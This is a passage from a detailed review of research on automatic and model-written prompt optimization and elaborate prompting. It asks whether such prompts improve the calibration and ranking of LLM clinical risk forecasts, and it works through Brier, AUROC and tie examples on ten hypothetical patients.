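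Early systems searched for a good prompt without diagnosing the errors of earlier ones. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). They showed a model a few questions with their answers, asked it to guess the instruction behind them, scored many guesses and kept the best. The chosen instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in one collection and 17 of 21 in another. Asking for variations on the best guesses improved the overall quality of the guesses but rarely produced a better top instruction, so the team left that step out by default.

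*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO). Its meta-prompt shows the model past prompts with their training accuracies, from worst to best, along with a few sample problems. In an example from *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), an empty instruction scores 40 and "Let's solve the problem" scores 72. The model then proposes several new prompts, and the search ends when new prompts no longer improve on the old ones or after a maximum number of steps. The best instruction for Google's PaLM 2-L on GSM8K was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," which reached 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for the popular "Let's think step by step."

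*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs a prompt on a small batch of cases, then has a model diagnose the problems and rewrite the prompt. The model sees the full record of each attempt, including the reasoning, the score and any written feedback. If the new prompt does better on that batch, GEPA scores it on a separate selection set and adds it to a pool. In tests on question answering, mathematics, instruction following and privacy, GEPA beat the leading prompt optimizer of the time by more than 10%. In one case, it turned a one-line prompt for writing search queries into a page of rules that included a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago, a detail so specific that it probably came from a training case. A search on a few dozen patients could likewise turn those patients' peculiarities into rules.

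GEPA can also make a prompt worse. In *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), GEPA started from a defective prompt on GSM8K, and accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5%. A method that tested several explanations of the errors in parallel reached 87.6% from the same prompt.

*FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run the whole optimization loop. Claude Code runs the current version, sorts the failures by cause and proposes one change. A separate agent checks the change for leaked data and broken rules. Claude Code can read individual training cases but only overall scores for the validation and test sets. It stops after 50 versions or ten rounds. If prompt edits appear insufficient, it may also change the pipeline, the sequence of model calls and ordinary code that produces an answer.

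FAPO beat GEPA in 15 of 18 comparisons across six benchmarks and three models, and its average lead over all 18 was 14.1 percentage points. Most of that lead came from pipeline changes, such as extra searches for evidence. In the six comparisons with these changes, FAPO led by an average of 33.8 points. In the other 12, where FAPO changed only the prompt, the published results give an average lead of about 4.3 points. These 12 include all three of FAPO's losses, which were on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. On a separate task, matching descriptions of software flaws to 263 categories, prompt edits raised GPT-5's accuracy from 72.1% to 76.1%.

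Some of the gains from refining prompts came from correcting the form of the answer. On one question-answering benchmark, the starting prompt for GPT-4.1-mini scored 39.2% on the validation set. A rule to keep answers brief raised that to 65.7%, and a rule to always give an answer raised it to 70.3%. The doctor's prompt already asks for a single number, so edits like these have much less room to improve a mortality forecast.

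### Why forecasts are harder to diagnose

Each of these benchmarks scores individual answers as better or worse. A forecast 0.1 risk of death for one patient is neither right nor wrong, because even with perfect calibration about ten in 100 patients with that forecast will die. A search that treats those ten deaths as errors will have a model look for what the forecasts missed. The model will probably find something plausible in ten records of seriously ill people, and the rewritten prompt will raise the forecasts for similar patients, most of whom survive.

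The hospital could avoid this by giving the model feedback on groups, such as "patients with forecasts near 0.1 died 22% of the time". GEPA could use this feedback because it accepts text alongside the score. However, its method for choosing which prompt to revise next creates another problem. GEPA finds the prompts with the best score on each case, removes any that another prompt beats overall, and picks among the rest in proportion to the number of cases on which each is best. This keeps prompts that solve a few hard problems the others fail.

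When the task is to forecast death, the same rule favours prompts that give extreme forecasts. Suppose 20 of 100 patients died, and the score for each patient is 1 minus the squared error. A prompt that gives everyone low forecasts will score best on all 80 survivors, and one that gives everyone high forecasts will score best on all 20 who died. A well-calibrated prompt with forecasts in between won't score best on any patient, so GEPA will never choose it for revision. It could still be selected at the end, because the final choice uses the average score, but until then the search will keep revising the two extreme prompts. This follows from the published algorithm, but nobody seems to have tested how much it matters in practice.

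### Another meaning of "calibration"

*Intent-based Prompt Calibration* (Levi, Brosh and Friedmann, 2024) uses "calibration" to mean adjusting a prompt until the model's answers match what the user intended. This is unrelated to calibration in the sense the hospital needs, where 20% of patients with a forecast of 0.2 die.

One system starts from a task description and a draft prompt. A model invents cases that are hard to classify, a person or another model labels them, and the system measures the current prompt's accuracy on them. A model then summarizes the errors and writes a new prompt. The loop ends when several rounds bring no improvement or when it reaches its limit.

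Levi and colleagues tested the method on detecting spoilers in film reviews. They simulated a user with strict preferences by writing a detailed prompt for GPT-4 Turbo and treating its answers as the correct labels. The draft prompt asked whether a review contained a spoiler. The final version called for "heightened sensitivity to nuanced language" and listed hints that should count as spoilers. The method recovered the simulated user's preferences better than OPRO and another competing method.

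This works for spoilers because the user decides what counts as one. A doctor's preferences do not determine who dies, so labels based on them cannot correct a forecast. Spoilers also made up nearly half of the invented cases but a clear minority of the real reviews. A mortality prompt tuned on invented patients, half of whom die, could lead the model to predict far too many deaths on a ward where one patient in five dies. The call for "heightened sensitivity" also resembles the safety warning in the invented hospital prompt.

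### The claim that meta-prompting always wins

De Wynter and colleagues use category theory to argue that meta-prompting always works better. If they were right, all this testing would be unnecessary. In their account, the objects are sets of texts, and the arrows between them are prompts that turn one text into another, such as a document into its summary. Joining two arrows means applying one prompt after another.

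Suppose X is the task description, Y is the user's material and Z is the output. Writing ⊗ for the joining of texts, the framework has the property

Hom(X ⊗ Y, Z) ≅ Hom(Y, Z^X).

The left side is the set of ways to get from the description and the material together to an output. The right side is the set of ways to use the material to select a prompt from Z^X, the set of prompts that lead from X to Z. The symbol ≅ means that the two sides correspond exactly. The framework defines meta-prompting as an arrow from Y to Z^X, which takes in material and returns a prompt. The paper then proves that a single such arrow can serve unrelated tasks, as long as it receives a description of each.

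De Wynter and colleagues also argue that the selected prompt is better, but nothing above establishes this, and they call the argument informal. They reason that a fixed prompt allows only one phrasing of the task, while meta-prompting can select the best phrasing for each piece of material. The best prompt in a set is at least as good as any fixed prompt in that set, but a real model returns whichever prompt it writes, which may be worse than the doctor's. The framework also assumes that the model is deterministic and follows its instructions correctly. De Wynter and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always true, and that their results cannot show whether one meta-prompting method is better than another.

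The framework also omits patient outcomes. For a mortality task, "0.2" and "0.4" are both acceptable outputs, and nothing in the mathematics represents how many patients with each forecast died. The framework therefore implies nothing about calibration or about whether the patients who died had higher forecasts than the survivors.

The accompanying experiments measured preferences about writing. GPT-4 either suggested improvements to a passage or continued it, with 300 samples for each task. Three professional annotators imagined that they had written each passage, then ranked three generated and three fixed prompts by suitability, and did the same for the resulting texts. Generated prompts ranked in the top three about 70% of the time and their outputs about 60%, compared with the 50% expected from random ranking. The preference was statistically significant. It is good evidence that tailored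 prompts help with writing suggestions, but not that they improve risk forecasts.

### Choices before the first run

The hospital must decide which model writes the prompt, and a more capable model does not always write a better one. When Yang, Wang and colleagues had different models write instructions for PaLM 2-L, it reached 74.5% accuracy on GSM8K with GPT-4's best instruction and 79.9% with the best one it wrote for itself. A prompt that helps one model can also hurt another. Sun and Wu took a prompt that GPT-4.1-nano had refined for recognizing geometric shapes and gave it to other models. Compared with a standard request for step-by-step reasoning, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 from 60.0% to 72.4% but lowered that of DeepSeek-V3 from 70.4% to 68.8%. The hospital should therefore compare prompts again if it changes its forecasting model.

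The hospital must also decide whether the model writing the prompt sees patient outcomes. If it doesn't, the hospital has to supply the ward's death rate itself. Commercial tools that use outcomes need few labelled cases. Google Cloud recommends 50 to 100 for its *Data-driven prompt optimizer*, which can run with as few as five. At a death rate of 20%, 50 patients would include about ten deaths, too few to choose reliably between similar prompts. If correct answers are missing, the tool can generate them with a Google model that the user has used before. Google intends this for moving prompts between models, but in mortality prediction it would replace real outcomes with that model's guesses.

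The search rewards whatever the chosen score measures. Google's standard options measure qualities such as fluency, correct answers and exact matches, but none scores probabilities. If the search rewards correct yes-or-no calls at a threshold of 0.5, forecasts of 0.10 and 0.45 for a patient who survives count equally, although their squared errors are 0.01 and about 0.20. Google allows one custom score, which must be higher for better answers, so the hospital could use 1 minus the squared error. Another suitable score, which APE offered in 2022, is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If the patient dies, a probability of 0.3 for "yes" scores −1.20 and 0.6 scores −0.51. On average, this score is highest when the probabilities match the true frequencies. AUROC compares pairs of patients, so it doesn't fit tools that score one answer at a time, and the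 hospital would have to calculate it separately for the best few prompts.

Finally, the hospital can use one prompt for everyone or a different one for each patient. The argument of de Wynter and colleagues concerns prompts tailored to each input. In *HIPO* (2026), a small model predicts how difficult a case is and picks one of five prompts to suit. It outperformed the methods it was compared with on a set of 27 tasks, at lower cost. However, when prompts vary, two patients with the same true risk could receive different forecasts merely because their prompts differed. Calibration also becomes harder to check. Each calibration curve needs about 200 deaths, so five prompts would need about 1,000, and a prompt written for a single patient would have no other cases to check it against.

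## Generated and elaborate prompts compared with plain ones

No published study appears to have compared a generated prompt with a plain one on the same high-stakes cases and measured both AUROC and calibration. The hospital therefore has to reason from experiments in settings that differ from its own. Most of these reported only ranking, accuracy or a Brier score.

### Prompts from commercial generators

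In the closest comparison, *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues gave models 100 yes-or-no forecasting questions about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The control prompt, as plain as the doctor's, asked for a probability between 0% and 100% and specified the answer format. In the second of two experiments, the researchers compared it with 18 longer prompts, including three from commercial tools: OpenAI's prompt generator, Anthropic's prompt generator and Anthropic's prompt improver. Six models answered the questions, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model o1.

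| Source of the prompt | Change in Brier score from the plain prompt | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's generator | −0.004 | −0.015 to 0.007 |
| OpenAI's generator | −0.003 | −0.014 to 0.008 |
| Anthropic's prompt improver | +0.006 | −0.005 to 0.017 |

A negative change in Brier score is an improvement. The intervals were calculated from the published test statistics, and all three include zero. The models' published average scores ranged from 0.207 to 0.218, while a forecast of 50% for every question would have scored 0.25. The intervals are narrow enough to make large effects unlikely. Halving the forecasts for the ten patients raised their Brier score by 0.046, and a change of that size would have been noticeable in this experiment.

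A simpler analysis in the same paper is slightly more favorable to the generators, but still suggests a small gain at best. The improvements were about 0.012 for Anthropic's generator and 0.011 for OpenAI's, each just significant on its own, but neither remained significant after correcting for the 18 prompts tested. The analysis also overstates the evidence because it treats about 460 forecasts per prompt as independent, although six models were answering the same 100 questions.

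The questions may also have left little room for any prompt to help. The models received no news, and some questions were close to coin tosses, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later. A patient's record contains much more information about the outcome, so the prompt's wording could improve or worsen predictions more at the hospital.

Schoenegger and colleagues reported neither AUROCs nor calibration curves for the individual prompts. The Brier score can stay the same even when discrimination and calibration both change greatly. Suppose a generated prompt gives the three patients who died forecasts of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Of the seven survivors, it gives four a forecast of 0.5, two 0.4 and one 0.2.

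| | Plain prompt | Invented generated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| AUROC | 0.786 | 1.000 |
| Average forecast (death rate 0.30) | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Patients above 0.25 | 4 | 9 |
| Net benefit | 0.133 | 0.100 |

With the generated prompt, the model ranks the patients perfectly, but its forecasts are so high that the specialist team would visit nine of the ten. At the hospital's threshold, the plain prompt leads to better decisions. Cruz and colleagues also found a trade-off between discrimination and calibration in real models when they asked for a number instead of an answer letter.

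### Testing the ingredients separately

A generated prompt usually combines several elements, such as an expert role, a sequence of steps and a warning about the stakes. In their first experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 37 human-written additions to the plain prompt, mostly one at a time, on four models. Telling the model that it was a superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) changed the Brier score by −0.001. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed it by −0.011, pleading that the forecast was personally important by +0.004, and warning against overconfidence by less than 0.001. None of these changes was statistically significant.

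The most promising additions were about base rates. One asked how often similar events had happened in the past (−0.011), and the other asked the model to imagine 100 similar cases and count those in which the event would occur (−0.014). Both effects were significant in the simpler analysis but not in the main one.

The only clear effects in the main analysis were harmful. A prompt to start from a prior probability and update it with the specific evidence raised the Brier score by 0.030, and a prompt to give several candidate answers before a final choice raised it by 0.033. The second experiment tested a five-step prompt by experienced human forecasters, which had the model estimate odds, imagine related events, and revise the odds in light of each. This prompt raised the score by 0.023. All three prompts sound like good practice, and a model writing a thorough forecasting prompt could easily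 include instructions like these.

The base-rate question and the request for step-by-step reasoning each improved the score by 0.011 when used alone, but together they changed it by less than 0.001. Part of the original gain was probably luck, because the best results among 37 attempts tend to overstate the real improvement. The hospital therefore shouldn't expect a page of individually sensible instructions to outperform a short request.

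### Nine models that rewrote their own prompts

In a master's thesis at the University of Georgia, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, Kacholia (2025) tested whether models could write better prompts after seeing outcomes. The commercial tools had written theirs without seeing any. Nine models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, answered 136 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, 87 for training and 49 for testing.

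For each question, the system collected news articles published before the question opened and averaged five forecasts from the model. After every five or ten training questions, the model received its forecasts and reasoning, summaries of the articles, an account of what had happened, and its Brier score. It wrote a critique, and another request turned the critique into a new prompt. This produced 18 rewrites with batches of five questions and nine with batches of ten. Kacholia then compared the first and last prompts on the test questions.

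No model improved significantly. The final prompt's Brier score was worse in 13 of the thesis's 17 comparisons, better in three and unchanged in one. All 17 used the same 49 questions, so they are far from independent, and most of the differences could be due to chance.

Only GPT-4o-mini changed significantly, and it got worse. With batches of five, its Brier score rose from 0.254 to 0.315 and its average forecast rose from 0.58 to 0.67. With batches of ten, its Brier score rose from 0.257 to 0.298 and its average forecast rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Only 53% of the test events happened, so the model-written prompts moved the average forecast further from the base rate. This is the closest this literature comes to measuring lost calibration directly. The higher average explains only part of the worse score. With batches of five, adding 0.09 to every forecast would have raised the Brier score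 by about 0.017, but it rose by 0.061. The rewritten prompts must also have changed the order or the spread of the forecasts.

The wording of the prompt affected some models much more than others. With batches of five, all 18 rewritten prompts gave GPT-4o-mini a significantly different Brier score from the original, but only one of the 18 did so for o3-mini. For GPT-4o, 12 of 18 prompts did so in batches of five, but none of nine did in batches of ten. The prompts grew about 8% longer with each rewrite, but the forecasts did not improve to match. DeepSeek R1 wrote an elaborate scheme of tiers, penalties and rates at which old evidence should lose weight.

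The hospital can draw only limited conclusions from this experiment. The starting prompt was a seven-step procedure that had performed best in earlier research, so it left less room for improvement than a plain prompt would have. With only 49 test questions, modest gains could have gone unnoticed. The system also adopted every rewrite automatically. Testing each one on separate validation cases first could have screened out those that made GPT-4o-mini worse.

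Kacholia's models may have received the wrong kind of feedback. Kacholia cites a 1992 experiment by Benson and Önkal in which people forecast college football games. Learning only who had won did not improve their forecasts. People who also learned how closely their stated probabilities matched the results became better calibrated, though their discrimination sometimes got worse. Kacholia's models received a Brier score for each batch of five or ten questions, which is far too few to show how often events with a forecast of 0.3 happen. A hospital with hundreds of past patients could give a model that information.

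### An early warning about elaborate strategies

Elaborate forecasting prompts looked even worse in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg et al., 2024), which tested Google's PaLM 2 on events from the company's internal prediction market. The basic prompt was a description of the event and a request for a probability. The other approaches, mostly chains of several prompts, included techniques that work for skilled human forecasters. The table gives the results for 78 events, with lower scores better in both columns.

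| Approach | Brier score | Weighted Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.122 | 0.196 |
| Searching news headlines | 0.124 | 0.195 |
| A longer single prompt | 0.148 | 0.210 |
| Arguing both sides | 0.155 | 0.216 |
| Starting from base rates | 0.156 | 0.254 |
| Averaging several personas | 0.171 | 0.186 |
| Breaking the event into parts | 0.190 | 0.205 |

Every alternative had a worse Brier score than the basic prompt, and the same was true on a separate test set. The basic prompt also beat the human traders, who scored 0.133. Pratt and colleagues suspected the basic prompt's advantage had little to do with skill, because PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities when it answered directly and most of the events did not happen. When the researchers asked for a rationale first, it gave higher probabilities.

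They tested this explanation by rewording each event as its opposite, so a question about a candidate winning became one about the candidate not winning. A consistent forecaster who gives a win a probability of 0.25 should give the opposite 0.75. PaLM 2's forecasts for the original events averaged 0.25, but its forecasts for the opposites implied an average of 0.40 for the originals, so the model was giving low numbers to both versions.

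The weighted Brier score is meant to correct for this bias. It averages the score for events that happened and the score for events that did not, so both groups count equally even when one is rare. On this measure, the headline search and the averaged personas do slightly better than the basic prompt, and the human traders beat them all at 0.175.

However, the hospital should not choose prompts by the weighted score, because it rewards badly calibrated forecasts. If one patient in five dies, giving deaths and survivals equal total weight makes each death count four times as much as each survival. A patient with a true risk of 20% would then get the best expected score from a forecast of 50%. The weighted score can still show that a prompt did well because it tended to produce low forecasts. An AUROC would have shown whether the elaborate strategies ranked events better, without rewarding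 poor calibration, but the paper does not report one.

PaLM 2 is now several generations old. The newer models in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiments had smaller losses, and most of the elaborate prompts made no detectable difference.

### Elaborate prompts for clinical tasks

Studies of medical tasks use cases closer to the hospital's, but their prompts are less like meta-prompting. In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B on 36 teaching cases from a medical manual. In each case, the model made successive decisions, such as which diagnoses remained possible, which tests to order and how to treat the patient.

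The researchers compared a basic prompt with versions of MedPrompt, a method designed for medical exam questions. It shows the model three solved cases, asks for step-by-step reasoning, and repeats the question with the answer options in a different order. People designed the method, but the models wrote the reasoning for the solved cases. The table gives the percentage of correct options each model chose, first with the basic prompt and then with MedPrompt using the most similar solved cases.

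| Decision | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tests to order | 24.8 → 36.9 | 46.5 → 71.5 | 39.1 → 41.8 |
| Essential immediate steps | 61.8 → 58.9 | 75.3 → 74.3 | 62.2 → 74.1 |
| Which diagnoses remain possible | 68.6 → 59.2 | 62.3 → 47.6 | 69.9 → 69.0 |
| Treatment | 71.0 → 50.2 | 67.6 → 67.6 | 72.8 → 69.5 |

The elaborate prompt helped most with choosing tests, where the models were weakest at first. On other tasks it mostly lowered scores or made no difference. Similar examples were not reliably better than random ones. Random examples raised Llama's score for choosing tests to 62.7%, and with them ChatGPT's score for choosing treatments fell less, to 66.1% instead of 50.2%.

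These percentages are imprecise because they come from few cases. After the researchers set aside 30% of the cases as a source of examples, about 15 remained for the question about tests and about 22 for the one about treatment. The score also counts only how many of the correct options a model selected, so a model that selected every option would score 100%. Some of the improvement in choosing tests could therefore come from ordering more of them. The experiment involved no probabilities, so it did not test calibration.

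In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues (2025) came closer to the hospital's task by asking models for probabilities based on real intensive-care records from Boston. The seven outcomes included death in hospital, sepsis, kidney injury and readmission within 30 days. The direct prompt contained the record, the question and an instruction to answer only with a number between 0 and 1. On each of six models, the researchers compared this prompt with four alternatives: step-by-step reasoning, self-reflection, role-playing and worked examples.

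No approach helped consistently. Worked examples did best overall, but on one of the two datasets they improved the AUROC in only 18 of the 42 combinations of model and outcome. The clearest gains were for readmission, where examples raised Gemini-2-Pro's AUROC by 0.077 and GPT-o3-mini's by 0.072, and step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-R1's by 0.091.

These gains are less impressive because they started from low scores. With the direct prompt, Gemini-2-Pro had an AUROC of 0.485 for readmission, slightly worse than guessing, and the improvement raised it to about 0.56. Logistic regression reached 0.733. The models may have started so low because they rated the sickest patients as most likely to return, although many of those patients died in hospital and could not be readmitted. None of the prompting strategies beat the conventional models on any outcome.

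The layout of the patient data mattered about as much as the prompting strategy. Gemini-2-Flash's AUROC, averaged over the seven outcomes, was 0.051 higher with a readable narrative than with a row of comma-separated values. Qwen3-235b did best with JSON and worst with comma-separated values. A generated prompt that also rearranges the record would mix the effect of the instructions with that of the layout, so the hospital should keep the layout fixed when comparing instructions.

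Brown and colleagues found that examples helped more consistently. Adding similar past patients to the prompt improved the ranking in every combination of model and dataset except GPT-3.5 on records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Even with the examples, their GPT models performed worse than the conventional ones.

Wang and colleagues measured ranking and classification but not calibration. Two sets of predictions can rank cases similarly but give different probabilities, as they did in Kuo and colleagues' brain-haemorrhage study.

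### A triage prompt that helped weaker models

The best evidence in favour of elaborate prompts comes from more recent models. In July 2026, Roberts (*Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, 2026) gave 23 models 20 invented referral letters and asked how soon each patient should see a specialist. The models included Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and several small, cheap ones. Each model triaged every letter three times, choosing among five categories from "within a day" to "within 12 months". Four rheumatologists had first triaged the letters independently and then agreed on the correct answers.

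A person wrote both prompts. The simple one gave the model an expert role, listed the categories and told it to choose the longest safe wait. The advanced one added step-by-step reasoning and told the model to ignore pain and the psychological or social effects of the illness. It also listed typical conditions for most categories, such as septic arthritis for emergency and osteoarthritis for routine.

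With the simple prompt, larger models were more accurate. With the advanced prompt, the smaller and older models improved considerably, and the link between size and accuracy disappeared. The variance in accuracy between models fell from 0.014 to 0.003, a drop in standard deviation from about 12 percentage points to about five. More expensive models also no longer had a clear advantage. The best models agreed with the experts on 18 of the 20 letters, although some still assigned dangerously long waits.

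Roberts suggests that the larger models could already supply the clinical reasoning and the unwritten triage policy, while the smaller ones needed both in the prompt. This explanation fits the results well, and it suggests that the finding may not carry over to a generated prompt, because the useful content came from a specialist who knew how Australian clinics assign priorities. A one-pass generator given only a short task description would have to guess those rules. A strong model might be able to write them for a weaker one, but Roberts did not test this.

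The lists of conditions in the advanced prompt may have given away the answers. Seventeen of the 20 letters shared a broad diagnosis or similar concept with one of the listed conditions. Roberts points out that in five letters the closest listed condition suggested the wrong urgency, so simple matching would have failed there, but it could still have helped with many of the other letters. The sample is also small, so one letter changes a model's accuracy by five percentage points. For eight letters, the experts accepted either of two neighbouring categories.

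More importantly for the hospital, the correct answers in this experiment were people's judgements, as they were for the film spoilers, so better agreement with them is not evidence of better mortality forecasts. The hospital could still give the model local facts it lacks, such as the ward's death rate, but it would need actual outcomes to find out whether those facts improve the forecasts.

### Matching the model's own confidence

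*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) did find large benefits from model-written prompts, but it tested a different property, whether models sound as uncertain as they are. Language models often state a guess in the same assertive tone as a well-known fact, and a general instruction to express uncertainty helped only slightly. The researchers wrote a master prompt about metacognition, the awareness and control of one's own thinking. A generator model used it to write instructions that other models followed when answering questions.

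The tests covered 14 models and ten datasets in areas such as general knowledge, science and mathematics. The generated instructions improved the match between expressed and internal confidence by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time. The same instructions worked across all the datasets.

The score for an answer with N separate claims, A₁ to A_N, is

F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |dec(Aₙ) − conf(Aₙ)|.

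Here dec(Aₙ) is how decisive the wording of a claim sounds, from 0 to 1, as rated by another model. Its ratings correlated only moderately with people's, at about 0.65 to 0.7. To measure conf(Aₙ), the tested model's internal confidence, the researchers had it answer the same question 20 more times and calculated how consistently those answers supported the claim. A score of 1 means the decisiveness of the wording exactly matches the consistency of the answers.

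Suppose a model writes that a patient will probably die, with a decisiveness of 0.8, and 16 of its 20 other answers agree. Its internal confidence is also 0.8, so F = 1. If only 20 of 100 patients with this prediction die, F is still 1, because the formula doesn't include outcomes. More cautious wording, with a decisiveness of 0.2, would have matched the death rate but lowered F to 1 − |0.2 − 0.8| = 0.4.

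A model can therefore be perfectly faithful to its own confidence and badly calibrated, or the reverse. Liu and colleagues found that existing methods for matching confidence to accuracy did little for faithfulness and sometimes reduced it. Faithful wording could still help a doctor notice when the model would give a different answer on another run. It would improve calibration only if the model's consistency tracked patient outcomes, and the hospital would need labelled cases to check that.

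*MetaFaith* also shows why the weak results from commercial generators do not rule out useful generated prompts. Its master prompt specified exactly which property to improve, whereas OpenAI's standing instructions do not mention probabilities. A master prompt about base rates and observed frequencies might produce better risk forecasts than a general-purpose tool, but none of these experiments tested one.

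### The evidence side by side

The table lists the comparisons by who wrote the prompt, starting with models.

| Source | Who wrote the prompt | Task | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues | OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools | 100 forecasting questions | Brier score | No clear change |
| Kacholia | Nine models, after seeing outcomes | 49 forecasting questions | Brier score | No significant gain; GPT-4o-mini worse |
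| Liu and colleagues, *MetaFaith* | A generator model with a specialized master prompt | Question answering | Match between expressed and internal confidence | Better |
| Chai and Zomorrodi | People, with examples partly written by models | Decisions in 36 clinical cases | Share of correct options chosen | Better for tests; mostly worse or unchanged for diagnosis and treatment |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | People | 100 forecasting questions | Brier score | Mostly no clear change; three prompts worse |
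| Pratt and colleagues | People | 78 events in a prediction market | Brier score | Worse |
| Wang and colleagues | People | Seven intensive-care outcomes | AUROC and two classification scores | Mixed; clearest gains for readmission |
| Roberts | A person | Triage of 20 referral letters | Agreement with experts | Better for weaker models |

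## How generated instructions can weaken the ranking of cases

A generated prompt lowers the AUROC only if it changes how the forecasts rank some patients relative to others. Adding 0.1 to every forecast, for example, does not change the ranking. But a new prompt can weaken the ranking by giving the same forecast to patients whose forecasts differed under the old prompt, drawing the model's attention to facts that predict little, changing the outcome that the model estimates, or revealing what the score is for. Researchers have studied these effects mostly with prompts that people wrote, so much of the argument about generated prompts is inference.

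### Coarse scales and tied patients

The invented hospital prompt has the model choose one of four risk tiers before it gives a probability. Once the model has written "high", it will probably give a number that fits that tier. Two patients it would otherwise have placed at 0.35 and 0.55 may both get 0.45. The instruction to choose the higher tier when in doubt also puts borderline patients in the same group as the sickest.

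Suppose the effect on the ten patients is extreme, so that everyone with a forecast of at least 0.3 under the plain prompt gets 0.8 and everyone else gets 0.2. Patients A and B, who died, rank above the five survivors at 0.2 and tie with the other two, D and E, so they score 6 points each. Patient C, who also died, ties with the five survivors at 0.2 and ranks below D and E, scoring 2.5. The total is 14.5 points out of 21.

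| | Plain prompt | Generated prompt with merged forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.786 | 0.690 |
| Tied pairs, out of 21 | 3 | 9 |
| Average forecast (death rate 0.30) | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.220 |
| Patients above 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| Net benefit | 0.133 | 0.133 |

The Brier score is now worse than the 0.210 from predicting the base rate for everyone. The net benefit stays the same because the hospital's threshold happens to separate the two groups. The ties do harm when the hospital has to choose between patients in the same group. If the ward has one free bed, a hospital using the plain prompt would give it to patient A, who died. With the generated prompt, four patients tie for the bed, and two of them survived.

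In *Distillation by Prompt*, Pawelek calculated the same kind of loss for a lender whose language model reads bank statements and scores applicants from 0 to 10. The AUROC was 0.645 for 12,884 applicants. Merging the scores into three groups lowered it to 0.601, and merging them into two lowered it to 0.571. The outcome was whether the loan went ahead after human review, so these figures measure agreement with underwriters, not repayment.

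Ties also put a ceiling on the AUROC. If every untied pair were in the right order, the value would be

AUROC_max = (untied pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

In the lender's data, 22.4% of the pairs were tied even on the original scale, which gives a ceiling of 0.888. For the ten patients with merged forecasts, the ceiling is (12 + 4.5)/21 = 0.786, so even perfect ordering of the untied pairs would only match the plain prompt's result.

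*B-CARE* (2026) isolates the effect more directly in a low-stakes experiment. It ranks a model's classifications of opinions by how likely they are to be wrong, using a score with seven possible values. On a dataset about COVID, about half of the texts shared the lowest value, and the seven-value score's AUROC was 0.094 to 0.097 lower than a finer score's. Using the finer score only to break ties raised the AUROC to about 0.77 to 0.79.

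Models give different cases the same score even without tiers. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) describes earlier work in which models' ratings of political texts clustered around a few numbers. In the intensive-care test by Jang and colleagues, seven values accounted for 86.5% of the probabilities stated by a second model, Qwen3-14B.

*Prognostic Risk Prediction using Large Language Models* (Markus and Seinen, 2025) also found that Qwen3-30B-A3B often repeated similar values within a narrow range. The study, done for OHDSI, a research network for health data, used records from Dutch general practitioners to predict dementia within five years, and heart failure or stroke in people with type 2 diabetes. The model's AUROC was 0.742 for dementia and 0.684 for heart failure or stroke. LASSO, a form of logistic regression that drops weak predictors, reached 0.841 and 0.779 and was much better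 calibrated.

Both methods received each patient's age, sex and the same 47 kinds of diagnosis and prescription, so the records allowed a better ranking than the language model produced. Markus and Seinen did not measure how much of the gap came from ties, some of which may have resulted from their request for two decimal places. Only 2.3% of the patients developed dementia, so many true risks were probably below 0.05, where two decimal places allow only five values.

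The researchers had a model write part of the prompt, a summary of the patient group and the outcome, but tested no human-written version for comparison. The link between generated prompts and ties is therefore still an inference, though a well-supported one. A new scale may also change the answers by more than rounding. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), changing the format, range or sign of a rating scale moved about one text in five to a different category. Processing after the forecast can create ties too. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* reports that isotonic recalibration, which fits a step-shaped function, slightly lowered the AUROC by creating ties.

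The hospital can detect this problem without knowing any outcomes by counting the distinct forecasts under each prompt and the share of patients who receive the most common one. With labelled cases, it can also use the plain prompt's forecasts to break the generated prompt's ties. For the ten patients, this restores the AUROC to 0.786, so merging the forecasts caused the whole loss.

### Checklists of plausible facts

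A model that writes instructions from only a task description will list facts that medical texts associate with death. The forecasting model then has to generate text about each fact, and that text influences the probability it outputs. If some of the facts don't distinguish patients who die from those who survive on the ward in question, including them adds noise to the predictions.

Suppose chronic illness is on the list and raises a patient's forecast by 0.15. Patients A, F and G have a chronic illness. A is one of the three patients who died, and F and G are two of the seven survivors, so chronic illness is almost useless for telling the groups apart. But F and G now have forecasts of 0.35, above B at 0.3 and C at 0.2, who both died, and the AUROC falls from 0.786 to 13.5/21 = 0.643. The loss could be smaller with other patients, and in a sample this small the AUROC could even rise by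 chance. Over many patients, noise of this kind usually weakens the ranking.

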